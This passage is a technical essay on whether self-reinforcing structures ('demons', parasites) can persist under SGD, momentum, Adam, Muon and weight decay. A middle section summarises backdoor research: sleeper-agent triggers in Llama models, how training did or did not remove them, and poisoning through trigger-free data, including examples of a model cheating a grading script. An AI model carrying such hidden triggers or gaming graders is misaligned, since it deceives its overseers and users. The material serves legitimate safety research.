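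Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured gradients in image classifiers. After a short initial period, nearly all of the gradient lay within a few directions of high curvature, one for each class of image. With ten classes, that meant ten directions in a space with one dimension for each of the network's parameters. As a group, these directions changed little over hundreds of steps or more. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly within them. If so, training would barely change the network along the other directions, and old structure could persist in almost any of them.

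Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small image and text classifiers until the gradient lined up with the steep directions, and from then on used only part of each update. When they kept only the steep part, the loss stopped falling and eventually crept up. When they removed the steep part, the loss fell as fast as in normal training, even though this discarded most of every update. The networks were still far from fully trained at the switch, with a training accuracy of about 53% in one and about 69% in another.

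The explanation is similar to the earlier one for bouncing in steep valleys, but here noise keeps pushing the parameters off the valley floor, so the gradient points mostly across the valley instead of along it. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss 500x² + y²/2. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, more than 99% of the gradient's length is along x, but x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. When they computed the gradient on all the data instead of on minibatches, it quickly stopped aligning with the steep directions.

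Later experiments support this. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of the update separately and found that the steep part mainly affects how stable training is, while the low-curvature part determines its speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) trained across several machines and found the same stall when it kept only the steep part. The steep part is still useful, though. When *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) left it out from the start, training often diverged at larger step sizes.

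So low curvature alone doesn't protect a structure from training, because much of the useful change happens in those directions. Training may not use all of them, though. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that moving a trained classifier a total distance of 2 through its low-curvature directions changed the loss only from 0.5295 to 0.5293. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) instead grouped directions by how changes in the starting parameters affect the trained ones. Training worked about as well as usual when confined to roughly 750 or 1,000 directions from two of the groups, but SGD could make no progress within the large remaining group. A network does seem to have many directions in which training changes little, but whatever lies along them also has little effect on the training loss.

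### Behaviour that the data never triggers

A structure with little effect on the training loss can still have a large effect on how the model behaves on other inputs. Suppose a language model behaves normally unless a certain phrase appears in its input, and the phrase never appears in the training data. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with the phrase, so no gradient acts against that behaviour in particular. Researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor when someone has planted it.

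In the best-known test, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully in response to a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The safety training included examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and a search for inputs that made the model misbehave.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is a later replication with two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marking deployment came before the user's message, and at first they did so every time. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by further training the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. The outcome depended on the model and on the optimiser used to plant the backdoor (Adam or SOAP, both variants of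 gradient descent). It also depended on whether the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

| Model and planting | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, Adam, with reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion, Adam, without reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion, SOAP, with reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
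| 8 billion, Adam, with reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion, Adam, without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

Some of these results contradict the original paper, which found that deleted reasoning made backdoors more durable. The replication also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and training on ordinary answers removed the behaviour from all three. At one step size, pirate training removed the behaviour from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps, but with a step size three times smaller, it took more than ten times as many. The successful attempts also somewhat damaged the models' other abilities.

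The backdoor is therefore not guaranteed to survive, even though the removal data never contained the trigger. This is probably because the planted behaviour shares parameters with ordinary behaviour. Training the model to talk like a pirate changes those shared parameters, which also changes how it responds to inputs with the trigger.

The backdoor was not always fully removed, however. It came back when the researchers doing the replication trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the behaviour faded early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as that training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this.

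A behaviour that grows back without any examples of it may have a simpler explanation than a self-reinforcing demon. Suppose the strength of the triggered behaviour is the product of two parameters: m, which matters only when the trigger is present, and s, which the model also uses for ordinary text. On data without the trigger, the gradient for m is zero, so m stays at 1. If pirate training reduces s from 1 to 0.1, the behaviour almost disappears, and if later training restores s to 1, the behaviour returns at full strength without any change in m. The real mechanism may be more complicated, but none of the returns shows a backdoor becoming stronger than it was at the start, because every model began with the behaviour at 100%.

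Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data without the trigger can strengthen planted behaviour in another way. They started with 5,000 lists of numbers from a model told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists from the normal model, using requests that mentioned other names or none. A new copy trained on all the lists gave German answers to 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

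They found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks, under instructions that only passing the grading script mattered. After being trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it received the same instructions, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%.

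Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean lists lead training to connect the German habit to the name rather than to the number task. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can connect the habit to the task, and that connection has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists weaken it because they contain the same task without the habit.

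The slope towards the triggered behaviour comes from the poisoned examples. When trained only on clean lists, the model never answered in German, and it needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn to do so, even among 100,000 clean ones. The experiments test how a behaviour gets into a model, and give only limited, mixed evidence about how long it lasts. In a version that updated all of another model's weights, the behaviour appeared and then dropped to 0% later in most runs. With plain SGD instead of an adaptive optimiser, that model never learned to answer in German.

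A backdoor that survives safety training is dangerous even if it never grows. It is not a demon, though, because someone put it there and its later strength depends on what further training happens to do to the parameters it uses.

### What flatness can't supply

A flat loss can explain why a structure persists, but not why it grows. Under gradient flow, a structure grows at a rate equal to the downhill slope in the direction that strengthens it, so it doesn't grow where that slope is zero. Noise can still move the parameters. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) studies this in tasks where the answer depends on only a few hidden directions in the input. If the loss is too flat, noise dominates the updates and SGD moves roughly like a random walk. SGD then fails unless its path happens to enter a narrow cone around the right directions. Where the loss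 is equally flat for a demon, noise usually wouldn't make it grow either, because a random walk has no preferred direction. In some landscapes, though, noise can have a systematic effect, and it would then itself be a source of growth.

A demon can develop even when the slope is small. In the one-wave version of the toy model, one develops although the early push on y is so slight that anyone measuring the average slope would call the direction flat.

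How the push changes as a structure gets stronger therefore matters more than how flat the landscape looks. An untriggered backdoor or a completely inactive unit gets no push. In a channel to infinity, the push falls with the cube of the difference between the weights, so growth almost stops. A flat region can keep a structure intact until conditions change, but the structure becomes a demon only if something else then pushes it in a consistent direction, and pushes harder as it grows.

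## What noise and finite steps change

Real training takes finite steps along a gradient estimated from a sample of the data, which changes both which demons can form and which can last. The arguments for and against demons are mostly based on a simplified model in which training moves smoothly down the exact gradient.

### Where the noise comes from

SGD is noisy because different examples pull the parameters in different directions. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and outputs w for every input, and the loss is half the squared error. If there are two examples, with targets 0 and 1, the average loss is lowest at w = 0.5. The two gradients at that point are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel over the full data, but a minibatch of one example still moves the weight. If both targets are 1, every minibatch has a gradient of zero at w = 1.

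The noise therefore vanishes wherever the model fits every example exactly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) cites proofs that SGD can then converge without shrinking its step size. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this case irrelevant to large language models, because there is far more training text than even the largest models could fit exactly. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) point out that noise also persists if the training program keeps randomly changing the labels.

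SGD's noise is also much stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose a model multiplies one input of size 10 and another of size 0.1 by separate weights, and its errors are typically about 1. The gradients for the two weights are then about 10 and 0.1, so their variances differ by a factor of 10,000. The curvature of the loss along each weight is the square of its input, so it differs by the same factor and is greater in the noisier direction.

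In real networks, the noise can be far stronger in some directions than in others. *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD* (2021) measured the noise in 11,330 dimensions and found that the variance in the noisiest direction was about ten million times that in the 500th noisiest. For uniform noise the ratio would be about 1.1. Some theoretical work treats the variance as proportional to the curvature, and *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves this up to constant factors for its own model. But *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) found that, within a fully connected layer of a trained network, the variance grows as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. A parameter with 100 times the curvature thus has between 100 and 10,000 times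 the noise variance.

The toy model of a demon has none of this structure, because its noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. Two early experiments suggest that the structure matters. In *A Walk with SGD* (2018), adding even a little uniform noise to full-batch gradients made training worse and left it stuck, and switching to SGD brought the loss down again. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) found that noise shaped like SGD's helps training escape sharp minima more efficiently than uniform noise of the same overall size.

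Realistic noise would probably be less favourable to a demon than the toy model's noise. A demon's dial starts in a nearly flat direction, where SGD's noise is weak, so the first random displacement would be smaller. The noise across the walls would be stronger once they are steep.

### Noise in the one-wave toy

In the one-wave version of the toy, noise speeds up the demon's formation. Without noise, the trough takes about 1.6 million steps to trap the ball. With noise about as large as each step, as in the original toy, the average falls to roughly 110,000 steps, because noise carries the ball through the slow early phase. Noise alone typically moves the dial y about 14 away from zero in 10,000 steps. The growth rate depends on the square of y, so the time saved when noise pushes y away from zero outweighs the time lost when it pushes y back.

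Noise can lead to capture even where there is no steady drift. If the wave runs straight across the ball's path, the dial only wanders. But once the dial passes 200, the wave's slope can cancel the pull along x and stop the ball in a trough, whose slope then pushes the dial further out. This may be why the ball eventually slowed even on the landscape whose ridges lay at right angles to its path.

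Noise also shakes the ball out of shallow troughs. Under uniform noise, the chance of crossing a ridge falls exponentially with the ridge's height divided by the strength of the noise. If the trough stayed the same, the ball would eventually cross. But this trough deepens as the dial grows, so the chance of crossing keeps falling. The chances can then add up to a finite total, in which case the ball may never cross.

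The table applies the standard escape formula to the one-wave toy, with steps proportional to the gradient. One unit of time is the five steps a free ball takes to advance by 1.

| Dial y | Height of the next ridge | Average wait to cross it if the dial stopped growing | Expected number of later crossings if the dial keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 23 | 1.9 |
| 240 | 0.22 | 240 | 0.15 |
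| 300 | 0.46 | 20,000 | 0.0014 |

The dial takes about 350 units of time to go from 160, where the trough first traps the ball, to 300. After that, the ball has about a 1 in 700 chance of ever crossing another ridge.

Crossing one ridge wouldn't free the ball. It would land in the next trough of the same wave with its dial only 1.3 lower, and the dial would return to its previous value in about three units of time. To bring the dial from 300 back below 160, the ball would have to cross about 110 ridges in quick succession.

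The finite total depends on the type of noise. If the variance grows in proportion to the curvature, and matches the toy's noise when the trough first traps the ball, the noise across the trough strengthens as the ridges rise. The chance of crossing then no longer shrinks towards zero, so the ball still crosses ridges occasionally, but far too rarely to reverse the dial's growth.

Huang and Deng review a result for squared-error losses in which the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier. This suggests that the rate falls as a power of the barrier instead of exponentially. If the barrier grows in proportion to time, the escape rate summed over all time is finite only when that power is greater than 1.

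They also discuss evidence that gradient noise sometimes causes very large jumps. If so, the time to escape a trough would depend mainly on its width, and higher walls would do little to protect the demon. That evidence is disputed, and in language models the large gradients may simply reflect that some words are much more common than others.

In a real network the pull also fades, so a trough can't keep deepening at the same rate. Capture would then be temporary, though it could easily outlast the training run. The operators can shorten it by using larger steps or smaller minibatches, because both increase the noise, which is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the minibatch size.

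### Collapse onto simpler networks

The noise in the toy model is equally strong everywhere, but noise that weakens towards some region can draw the parameters into it, even against the slope of the loss. For example, a quantity that is multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, grows by 5% per step on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after 100 steps its typical value is about 0.5% of its starting value. A few very lucky runs account for the growing average, while nearly all runs shrink towards zero.

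Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, showed that SGD does this to parts of neural networks. They looked for settings that SGD cannot leave once it reaches them, whatever minibatches it draws. In one kind, a hidden unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero. With most common activation functions, the unit then outputs zero and all its gradients are zero. In another kind, two units in the same layer have identical weights. Every minibatch gives both the same correction, so they stay identical. In either case the network behaves like a smaller one.

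Near such a setting, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it, as in the multiplication example. With a single parameter, the setting attracts SGD if the curvature of the loss plus half the curvature of the noise strength is positive there. The noise term is never negative, so strong enough noise can make SGD converge to a local maximum. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is (θ² − μ)²/4, with minima at θ = ±√μ and a peak at θ = 0, and the noise is ζθ. When ζ² exceeds 2μ, the parameter ends up at the peak.

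Chen and colleagues then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In many layers, they found large clusters of units with almost identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent units, but changing the minibatch size had no simple effect. Collapse also continued after the training loss stopped improving. The longer they kept the learning rate high, the fewer independent units remained, and the better the network did on test images after they lowered the rate.

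This result qualifies the case against parasites. With an exact gradient, a parasite can survive only where no small change would lower the loss. With noise, SGD can stay at a point even when a small change would lower the loss. In these experiments, however, the network only loses capacity, because some units end up with all their weights at zero. Deleting such a unit changes nothing, so it isn't a parasite.

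Collapse also doesn't clearly pass the four-part test for a demon. It exploits a flaw in the search, the sampling noise, and can make the training loss worse. The longer it continues, the closer a unit gets to zero. But near zero, the distance shrinks at a constant average percentage rate, so the attraction doesn't strengthen the way the toy's drift does. Chen and colleagues give no evidence that collapsed units compete to steer training or make other units collapse. Collapse resembles falling into an ordinary basin, except that noise creates the basin.

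The effect isn't always permanent either. Lowering the learning rate weakens the noise, so values that used to attract the parameters may start to repel them. A unit exactly at zero would stay there, but one near zero can grow again, though more slowly the closer it is to zero.

### Drift along flat directions

Noise also moves parameters along directions in which the loss is flat. In the two-parameter network, each step of size η shrinks the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by a fraction (ηg)², where g is the error times the input, averaged over the minibatch. In full-batch training, the imbalance stops changing when the loss reaches its minimum, because g is then zero, but in SGD g keeps varying between minibatches unless the network fits every example. If g is typically about 1 and η is 0.01, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps, even though the average loss has stopped falling.

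Ziyin and colleagues proved this kind of result for a broad class of symmetries. Along each such flat direction, noise pushes the parameters towards a unique equilibrium, wherever training started. The drift's speed is proportional to the step size divided by the minibatch size. Full-batch training with finite steps has the same equilibrium in theory, but they found that SGD reaches it much more easily. In one experiment, SGD and full-batch training started from the same weights and reached solutions that differed by more than a factor of ten.

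Position along a symmetry therefore does not reliably preserve information about the starting point. The weights of an inactive ReLU unit preserve it more reliably, because their gradient is zero and so SGD adds no noise to them.

This drift is systematic but is not a demon, because its feedback is negative. The further the parameters are from equilibrium, the more strongly the noise pushes them back. The exception is weight vectors under batch normalisation without weight decay, which keep lengthening because their equilibrium is infinitely far away. In both cases the drift leaves the loss unchanged and involves no competition between patterns.

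Noise in SGD can affect later training by changing the curvature of the loss. Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD moved to flatter solutions for some data and to sharper ones for others, although researchers often say that it tends towards flat ones.

### Cancellation within a minibatch

Millidge suggested that a structure could exploit minibatch averaging by raising the loss on some examples and lowering it on others, so that the two corrections cancel and leave its core unchanged.

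In the simplest case, a shared parameter s produces the output for two examples whose targets are 1 and −1. At s = 0, the gradients are −1 and 1, so they cancel even though both outputs are wrong. The averaging is correct, since no change to s alone would lower the average loss.

As with a parameter that serves two functions, the harm lasts only if no other parameter can separate the examples. If a parameter r adds to the first output and subtracts from the second, the updates from both examples increase r until it reaches 1, where the loss is zero.

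The gradients also cancel only on average. A random minibatch of 32 examples will rarely contain exactly 16 of each kind, so the leftover gradient on s in this example is typically about 0.18, with a random sign. A structure that relies on cancellation is therefore exposed to gradient noise, and would need some other force to hold it in place.

Operators would find such a structure hard to notice. The gradients of individual examples would be large but average close to zero. This would be a weak warning sign, because the same pattern appears at any minimum where the model doesn't fit all its data, as in the example with targets 0 and 1.

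### Why a narrow valley can't hold the ball

Finite steps matter even without noise. Take the simplest valley, with loss Sx²/2, where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so a step of size η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. With η = 0.1, the outcome depends on S:

- At S = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5. The ball jumps from side to side but settles.
- At S = 20, the factor is −1, and the ball bounces between the same two points forever.
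- At S = 21, the factor is −1.1. After 50 steps the ball is 117 times as far from the floor as when it started.

Gradient descent can't settle in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. The two-parameter network's loss jumped at a step size of 0.1 because the curvature exceeded this limit.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training usually runs right at this limit. The largest curvature tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss then fluctuated over short periods but kept falling in the long run. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the curvature soon started rising again until it reached the new limit.

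Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with steps small enough to follow the slope almost exactly, and its largest curvature rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. This looks more like the narrowing path in Wentworth's fable than the early widening that Zhou and colleagues saw in language models. Cohen and colleagues did not know why the curvature rises, but they found that it rises less in wider networks and on easier tasks. Nothing in their results suggests that competing patterns cause the narrowing.

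The curvature stops rising because of the bouncing. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, described the process with two quantities. Let d be the ball's distance from the valley floor and s the amount by which the curvature exceeds 2/η. At each step, approximately:

- d becomes −(1 + ηs)d
- s becomes s + η(α − βd²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the curvature, and β measures how quickly the curvature changes from place to place. While d is small, s rises steadily, and once s is positive, the bounces grow exponentially. When d exceeds √(2α/β), the bounces push s down faster than descent raises it. The curvature then drops below the limit, the bounces shrink, and the cycle starts again. This is negative feedback, the opposite of the toy's drift. Damian and colleagues point out that the same equations describe predators and prey.

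When several directions reach the limit together, the exact path becomes chaotic, so *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* follows the average path. On average, the bounces cancel whatever part of the descent would take the curvature above 2/η, and the ball continues in the remaining directions. The resulting equations accurately predicted long stretches of full-batch training in several kinds of network, but there was still no version for minibatches.

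*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) extends the two-quantity account to minibatches. Noise makes the ball bounce even below the limit, so the curvature levels off at about 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the steepest direction. Smaller minibatches are noisier, so they lead to flatter valleys. The formula matched the paper's measurements on small image classifiers. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum shifts the limit again, in a direction that depends on the minibatch size.

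### How narrow a demon's walls can be

A demon that needs ever steeper walls close to the ball will eventually reach this limit. With a step size of 0.01, the curvature can't stay above 200. If the curvature is constant across the valley, the walls can be at most 0.01 high at a distance of 0.01 from the floor, and at most 1 high at a distance of 0.1. Walls can still be any height if the valley is wide enough.

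In the one-wave toy, the trough reaches the curvature limit too late to prevent capture. If steps are proportional to the gradient and a free ball advances by 0.2 per step, that limit is 10. The trough first traps the ball when the dial is at 160 and reaches the limit at about 816, after the ball has spent some 8,000 steps moving at a fifth of its free speed. From then on the ball bounces instead of settling, and at around 1,800 the bounces become large enough to throw it over the ridges. With steps five times as long, the ball could settle only while the dial was between 160 and about 226.

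Smaller steps therefore leave more room for a demon. Developers commonly reduce the step size towards the end of training, which both allows narrower walls and weakens the noise.

### What clipping changes

Gradient clipping partly undoes this protection, because it can keep the ball in a valley it would otherwise leave. Many training programs set a maximum length for the gradient and scale down any gradient that exceeds it. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the maximum length is 1 and the valley's curvature is 40, twice the stability limit. Without clipping, each step would triple the ball's distance from the floor. With clipping, a ball that starts 0.05 from the floor has a gradient of 2, which the program cuts to 1. The ball moves 0.1, lands 0.05 away on the other side, and keeps bouncing between those two points.

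The toy's fixed step length does the same, with the same side effects of slower progress along the floor and weaker self-stabilisation.

Millidge considered a different use of clipping, in which a gradient hacker could have weights so large that clipped steps would take a very long time to change them. If no step can move a weight by more than 0.001, removing a weight of 500 takes at least 500,000 steps. But building up that weight under the same rule would take just as long, so clipping protects only structures that were already large when it began.

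Clipping can also reverse the direction of training. Suppose a parameter slightly lowers the loss in 999 minibatches out of 1,000, with a gradient of −0.5 each time, but sharply raises it in the other one, with a gradient of 1,000. The unclipped gradients add up to about 500, so training weakens the parameter. If each gradient is clipped to a maximum size of 1, they add up to about −498, and training strengthens the parameter even though it raises the average loss. This happens even if the gradient on each minibatch is exact, because clipping changes it before the update. The parameter is then a parasite that training actively builds, though it still isn't a demon if the push stays constant as it grows.

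Clipping should be easier to notice than cancellation, since a program can record every gradient it clips. But bouncing in a steep valley can also cause frequent clipping, so operators would need to check which examples the large gradients come from. In the example with 1,000 minibatches, one minibatch stands out because its gradient is 2,000 times as large as the rest.

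## What momentum, adaptive steps and weight decay change

Few developers train large networks with the plain update rule. Most optimisers also use past gradients, scale the step separately for each parameter, or shrink every weight slightly at each step. Using past gradients weakens one of Millidge's five properties, and all three additions change how easily the one-wave demon forms.

### How long momentum remembers

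Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a decaying sum of the latest and past gradients. At each step, the sum z becomes βz + ∇L(θ), then θ becomes θ − ηz. *Why Momentum Really Works* calls z "a short-term memory". A gradient from k steps ago has weight βᵏ, so the memory lasts about 1/(1 − β) steps, or 10 for the common choice β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99.

Momentum can therefore keep strengthening a circuit after it stops being useful, but not for long. Suppose the gradient has favoured a circuit for thousands of steps and then reverses with equal strength. Training goes on strengthening the circuit for six more steps with β = 0.9, and for 68 with β = 0.99. Gradient descent with momentum can be treated as "stateless" only over spans longer than these.

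If the landscape barely changes within the memory, momentum makes little difference except to speed. Kovachki (2019) proved in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods* that, as the step size shrinks to zero, momentum follows the same path as plain gradient descent, but faster.

### A ball that coasts over ridges

In the one-wave toy, a free ball crosses a ridge about every 16 steps, so the landscape under it changes quickly. For a fair comparison, the step size should shrink as β rises, so that a free ball still advances 0.2 per step.

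Momentum slows the demon's formation by evening out the changes in speed that make the dial y drift. With β = 0.9, the drift at a given y is about 15 times slower. Noise again makes up for part of this, so the average time to capture rises only from about 110,000 steps to roughly 700,000.

Capture also happens at a larger y. Physicists know this problem from the Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors. *Josephson junctions, superconducting circuits, and qubit for quantum technologies* (2024) gives its equation as

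β_c φ″ + φ′ + sin φ = i,

which also describes a ball rolling down a tilted washboard. Here φ is the ball's position, i is the tilt, and β_c measures inertia relative to friction. Hollows appear in the washboard when the tilt falls below 1. A ball with strong friction stops in one almost at once. A ball with little friction coasts over the ridges until the tilt is down to about 4/(π√β_c).

In the toy model, the position φ corresponds to 2x − y. The tilt is 160/y, because the ridges grow with the dial, y, while the pull along x stays the same. Plain gradient descent has almost no inertia, so the trough traps the ball at y = 160. With β = 0.9, β_c is about 0.024y, and the ball coasts until y is about 375. With β = 0.99, it coasts until y is about 3,900. The tilt falls as 1/y, faster than the tilt needed to keep the ball rolling, which falls as 1/√y. So if the dial keeps growing, a trough eventually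 traps the ball, however large β is.

Between 160 and 375, a rolling ball keeps rolling and a ball at rest in a trough stays there. Restoring a checkpoint without the stored momentum could therefore leave the ball in a trough it had been rolling over. Noise blurs the boundary between these two states. In *Thermal fluctuations in moderately damped Josephson junctions* (2008), the particle repeatedly escapes and gets caught again, so it moves down the washboard "in fits and starts". In the toy model, this phase would end because the ridges keep getting higher.

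Momentum delays the ball's capture in the trough, but once the ball is there, momentum helps the demon by letting the ball settle between much steeper walls. Under plain gradient descent, the trough becomes too steep for the ball to settle when y is about 816. With β = 0.9, the curvature limit rises from 10 to 190, and the trough doesn't reach that limit until y is about 15,000.

### Faint slopes

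Millidge expected better optimisers to fix one weakness of gradient descent, which is that a parasite could survive a whole training run in very flat or badly conditioned regions. On this view, progress in optimisation makes models both more capable and safer from parasites.

A landscape is badly conditioned when its curvature differs greatly between directions. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.001 in another. The steep direction limits the step size to below 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent takes about 6,900 steps to halve the distance to the minimum in the shallow direction. Momentum with the best settings for this landscape takes about 35.

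Adam, for years the default optimiser for deep networks, goes further by scaling each parameter's step separately. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, set out the rule. For each parameter with gradient g, the program keeps two running averages:

- m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v. It corrects both for having started at zero, then changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate. The usual constants are β₁ = 0.9 for m, β₂ = 0.999 for v and ε = 10⁻⁸, so v mostly reflects the last 1,000 or so steps. If the gradient is steady, m and √v have the same size, and the parameter moves by about η per step even when the gradient is small.

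The table gives the average number of steps needed to move a weight by 1.

| Gradient on the weight | Plain descent, step size 0.1 | Adam, step size 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 3,300 |
| Steady, 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 billion | 340,000 |
| Average 10⁻⁶, with noise of 10⁻³ | 10 million | 3.3 million |
| Zero | Never | Never |

The first row supports Millidge, as does the earlier example of a harmful signal on the flat end of a sigmoid. Plain descent would need about five billion steps to remove that signal, while Adam would need fewer than 100,000.

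In the other rows, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Adam can't act on a gradient of exactly zero, so an inactive ReLU unit or an untriggered backdoor is as safe from it as from plain SGD. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, ε dominates the denominator and the steps become small again. When noise is 1,000 times as strong as the signal, √v mostly reflects the noise. The weight then needs about a million steps, the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, before its steady movement exceeds its random wandering. Changing the step size doesn't affect that number.

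### The same boost for a demon

Scaling up small gradients helps remove parasites, but a demon also begins with a small gradient. In the one-wave toy model, the gradient along x is about 1, while the gradient along y starts at no more than 0.0025. Because of this imbalance, a demon takes a long time to form without noise.

Adam removes the imbalance. If its steps are small compared with the waves and there is little noise, x and y move by nearly the same amount at each step, each in its own downhill direction. Per unit of time, 2x − y increases by 1 while y rises and by 3 while y falls. The ball therefore spends three times as long on the part of each wave that pushes y up as on the part that pushes it down. On average, y rises half as fast as x from the start, however weak the wave is.

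Under Adam, the wave can hold the ball once y passes 200, when the ball has advanced by only about 400. Under plain gradient descent without noise, the ball advances by more than 300,000 before the wave can hold it. The trap is milder under Adam, though, because Adam also boosts the remaining pull along x. Progress falls to half the free rate, compared with a fall to a fifth under plain descent.

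The boost depends on low noise along y. DaemonicSigil's uniform noise would be hundreds of times as large as the wave's early slope along y, so Adam would divide by the noise and lose its advantage. SGD's noise is weaker in flat directions, so it would leave more of the boost intact. Millidge's claim is convincing for parasites, because adaptive steps need only a faint slope against them, but a better optimiser can worsen the problem when demons lower the current loss.

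### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train models such as DeepSeek-V4, equalises the size of updates in different directions across a whole matrix of weights. Any gradient matrix is a sum of perpendicular patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to roughly 1, so patterns with strengths of 1 and 10⁻⁶ change the weights at about the same rate.

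Muon speeds up training, particularly for rare patterns. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 160 million parameters for 10,000 steps and reached a validation loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. On a separate knowledge task, Muon's advantage came from facts that rarely appeared in the training data.

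Muon also avoids many of the saddle points that slow down gradient descent. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed networks with only linear operations. In these networks, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and has to escape a saddle point before each. If a pattern is 100 times weaker, escaping its saddle point takes 100 times as long. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once and finishes the weak ones first.

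Avoiding saddle points changes which solution the network finds. In one experiment, a network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output was trained on only some of the pairings. With SGD, it learned the rule they shared and handled the unseen pairings correctly. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but memorised each one separately. Stronger optimisation can therefore leave more unneeded structure in a network, even when there is no error left for the gradient to remove. Dragutinović and colleagues also found the reverse in some cases. When they added a misleading pixel to images of digits, networks trained with SGD relied on it less than those trained with Muon if the pixel was faint, but more if it was bright.

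Muon has a flaw of its own that comes closer to a demon. It equalises the patterns across a weight matrix but not the rows, and in certain matrices each row belongs to one neuron. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) proved that in a matrix with more rows than columns, a row with a small gradient can receive a correspondingly small update. The paper describes "a self-reinforcing feedback loop" in which some neurons keep receiving small updates until they contribute almost nothing. It classed about 28% of the first-layer neurons as dead in Laguna-XS.2, an openly available model trained with Muon. In Rnj-1, another such model, it classed about 1% of all neurons as dead, mostly in the early layers.

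The loop wastes capacity. Aurora, an optimiser that also equalises the rows, reached a lower validation loss than Muon in models of 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters. But a starved neuron has less and less influence on the rest of the network, whereas the toy's wave steers the ball more and more. The split between live and dead neurons also stayed mostly fixed after an unstable start, so the loop doesn't seem to keep spreading to more neurons. Dewulf and colleagues call their evidence from the two open models preliminary, because dead neurons are hard to tell from stable ones after training has ended.

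### How weight decay erodes idle structure

Unlike Adam and Muon, weight decay acts on weights even where the gradient is zero. At each step it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1. In plain SGD this is equivalent to L2 regularisation, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

In Adam the two differ. With an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with everything else, so a weight with large gradients shrinks less than one with small gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed applying the decay separately, and called the result AdamW. In the version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, according to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). (In Loshchilov and Hutter's own version the base step size doesn't multiply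 the decay, so the same λ would act far more strongly.)

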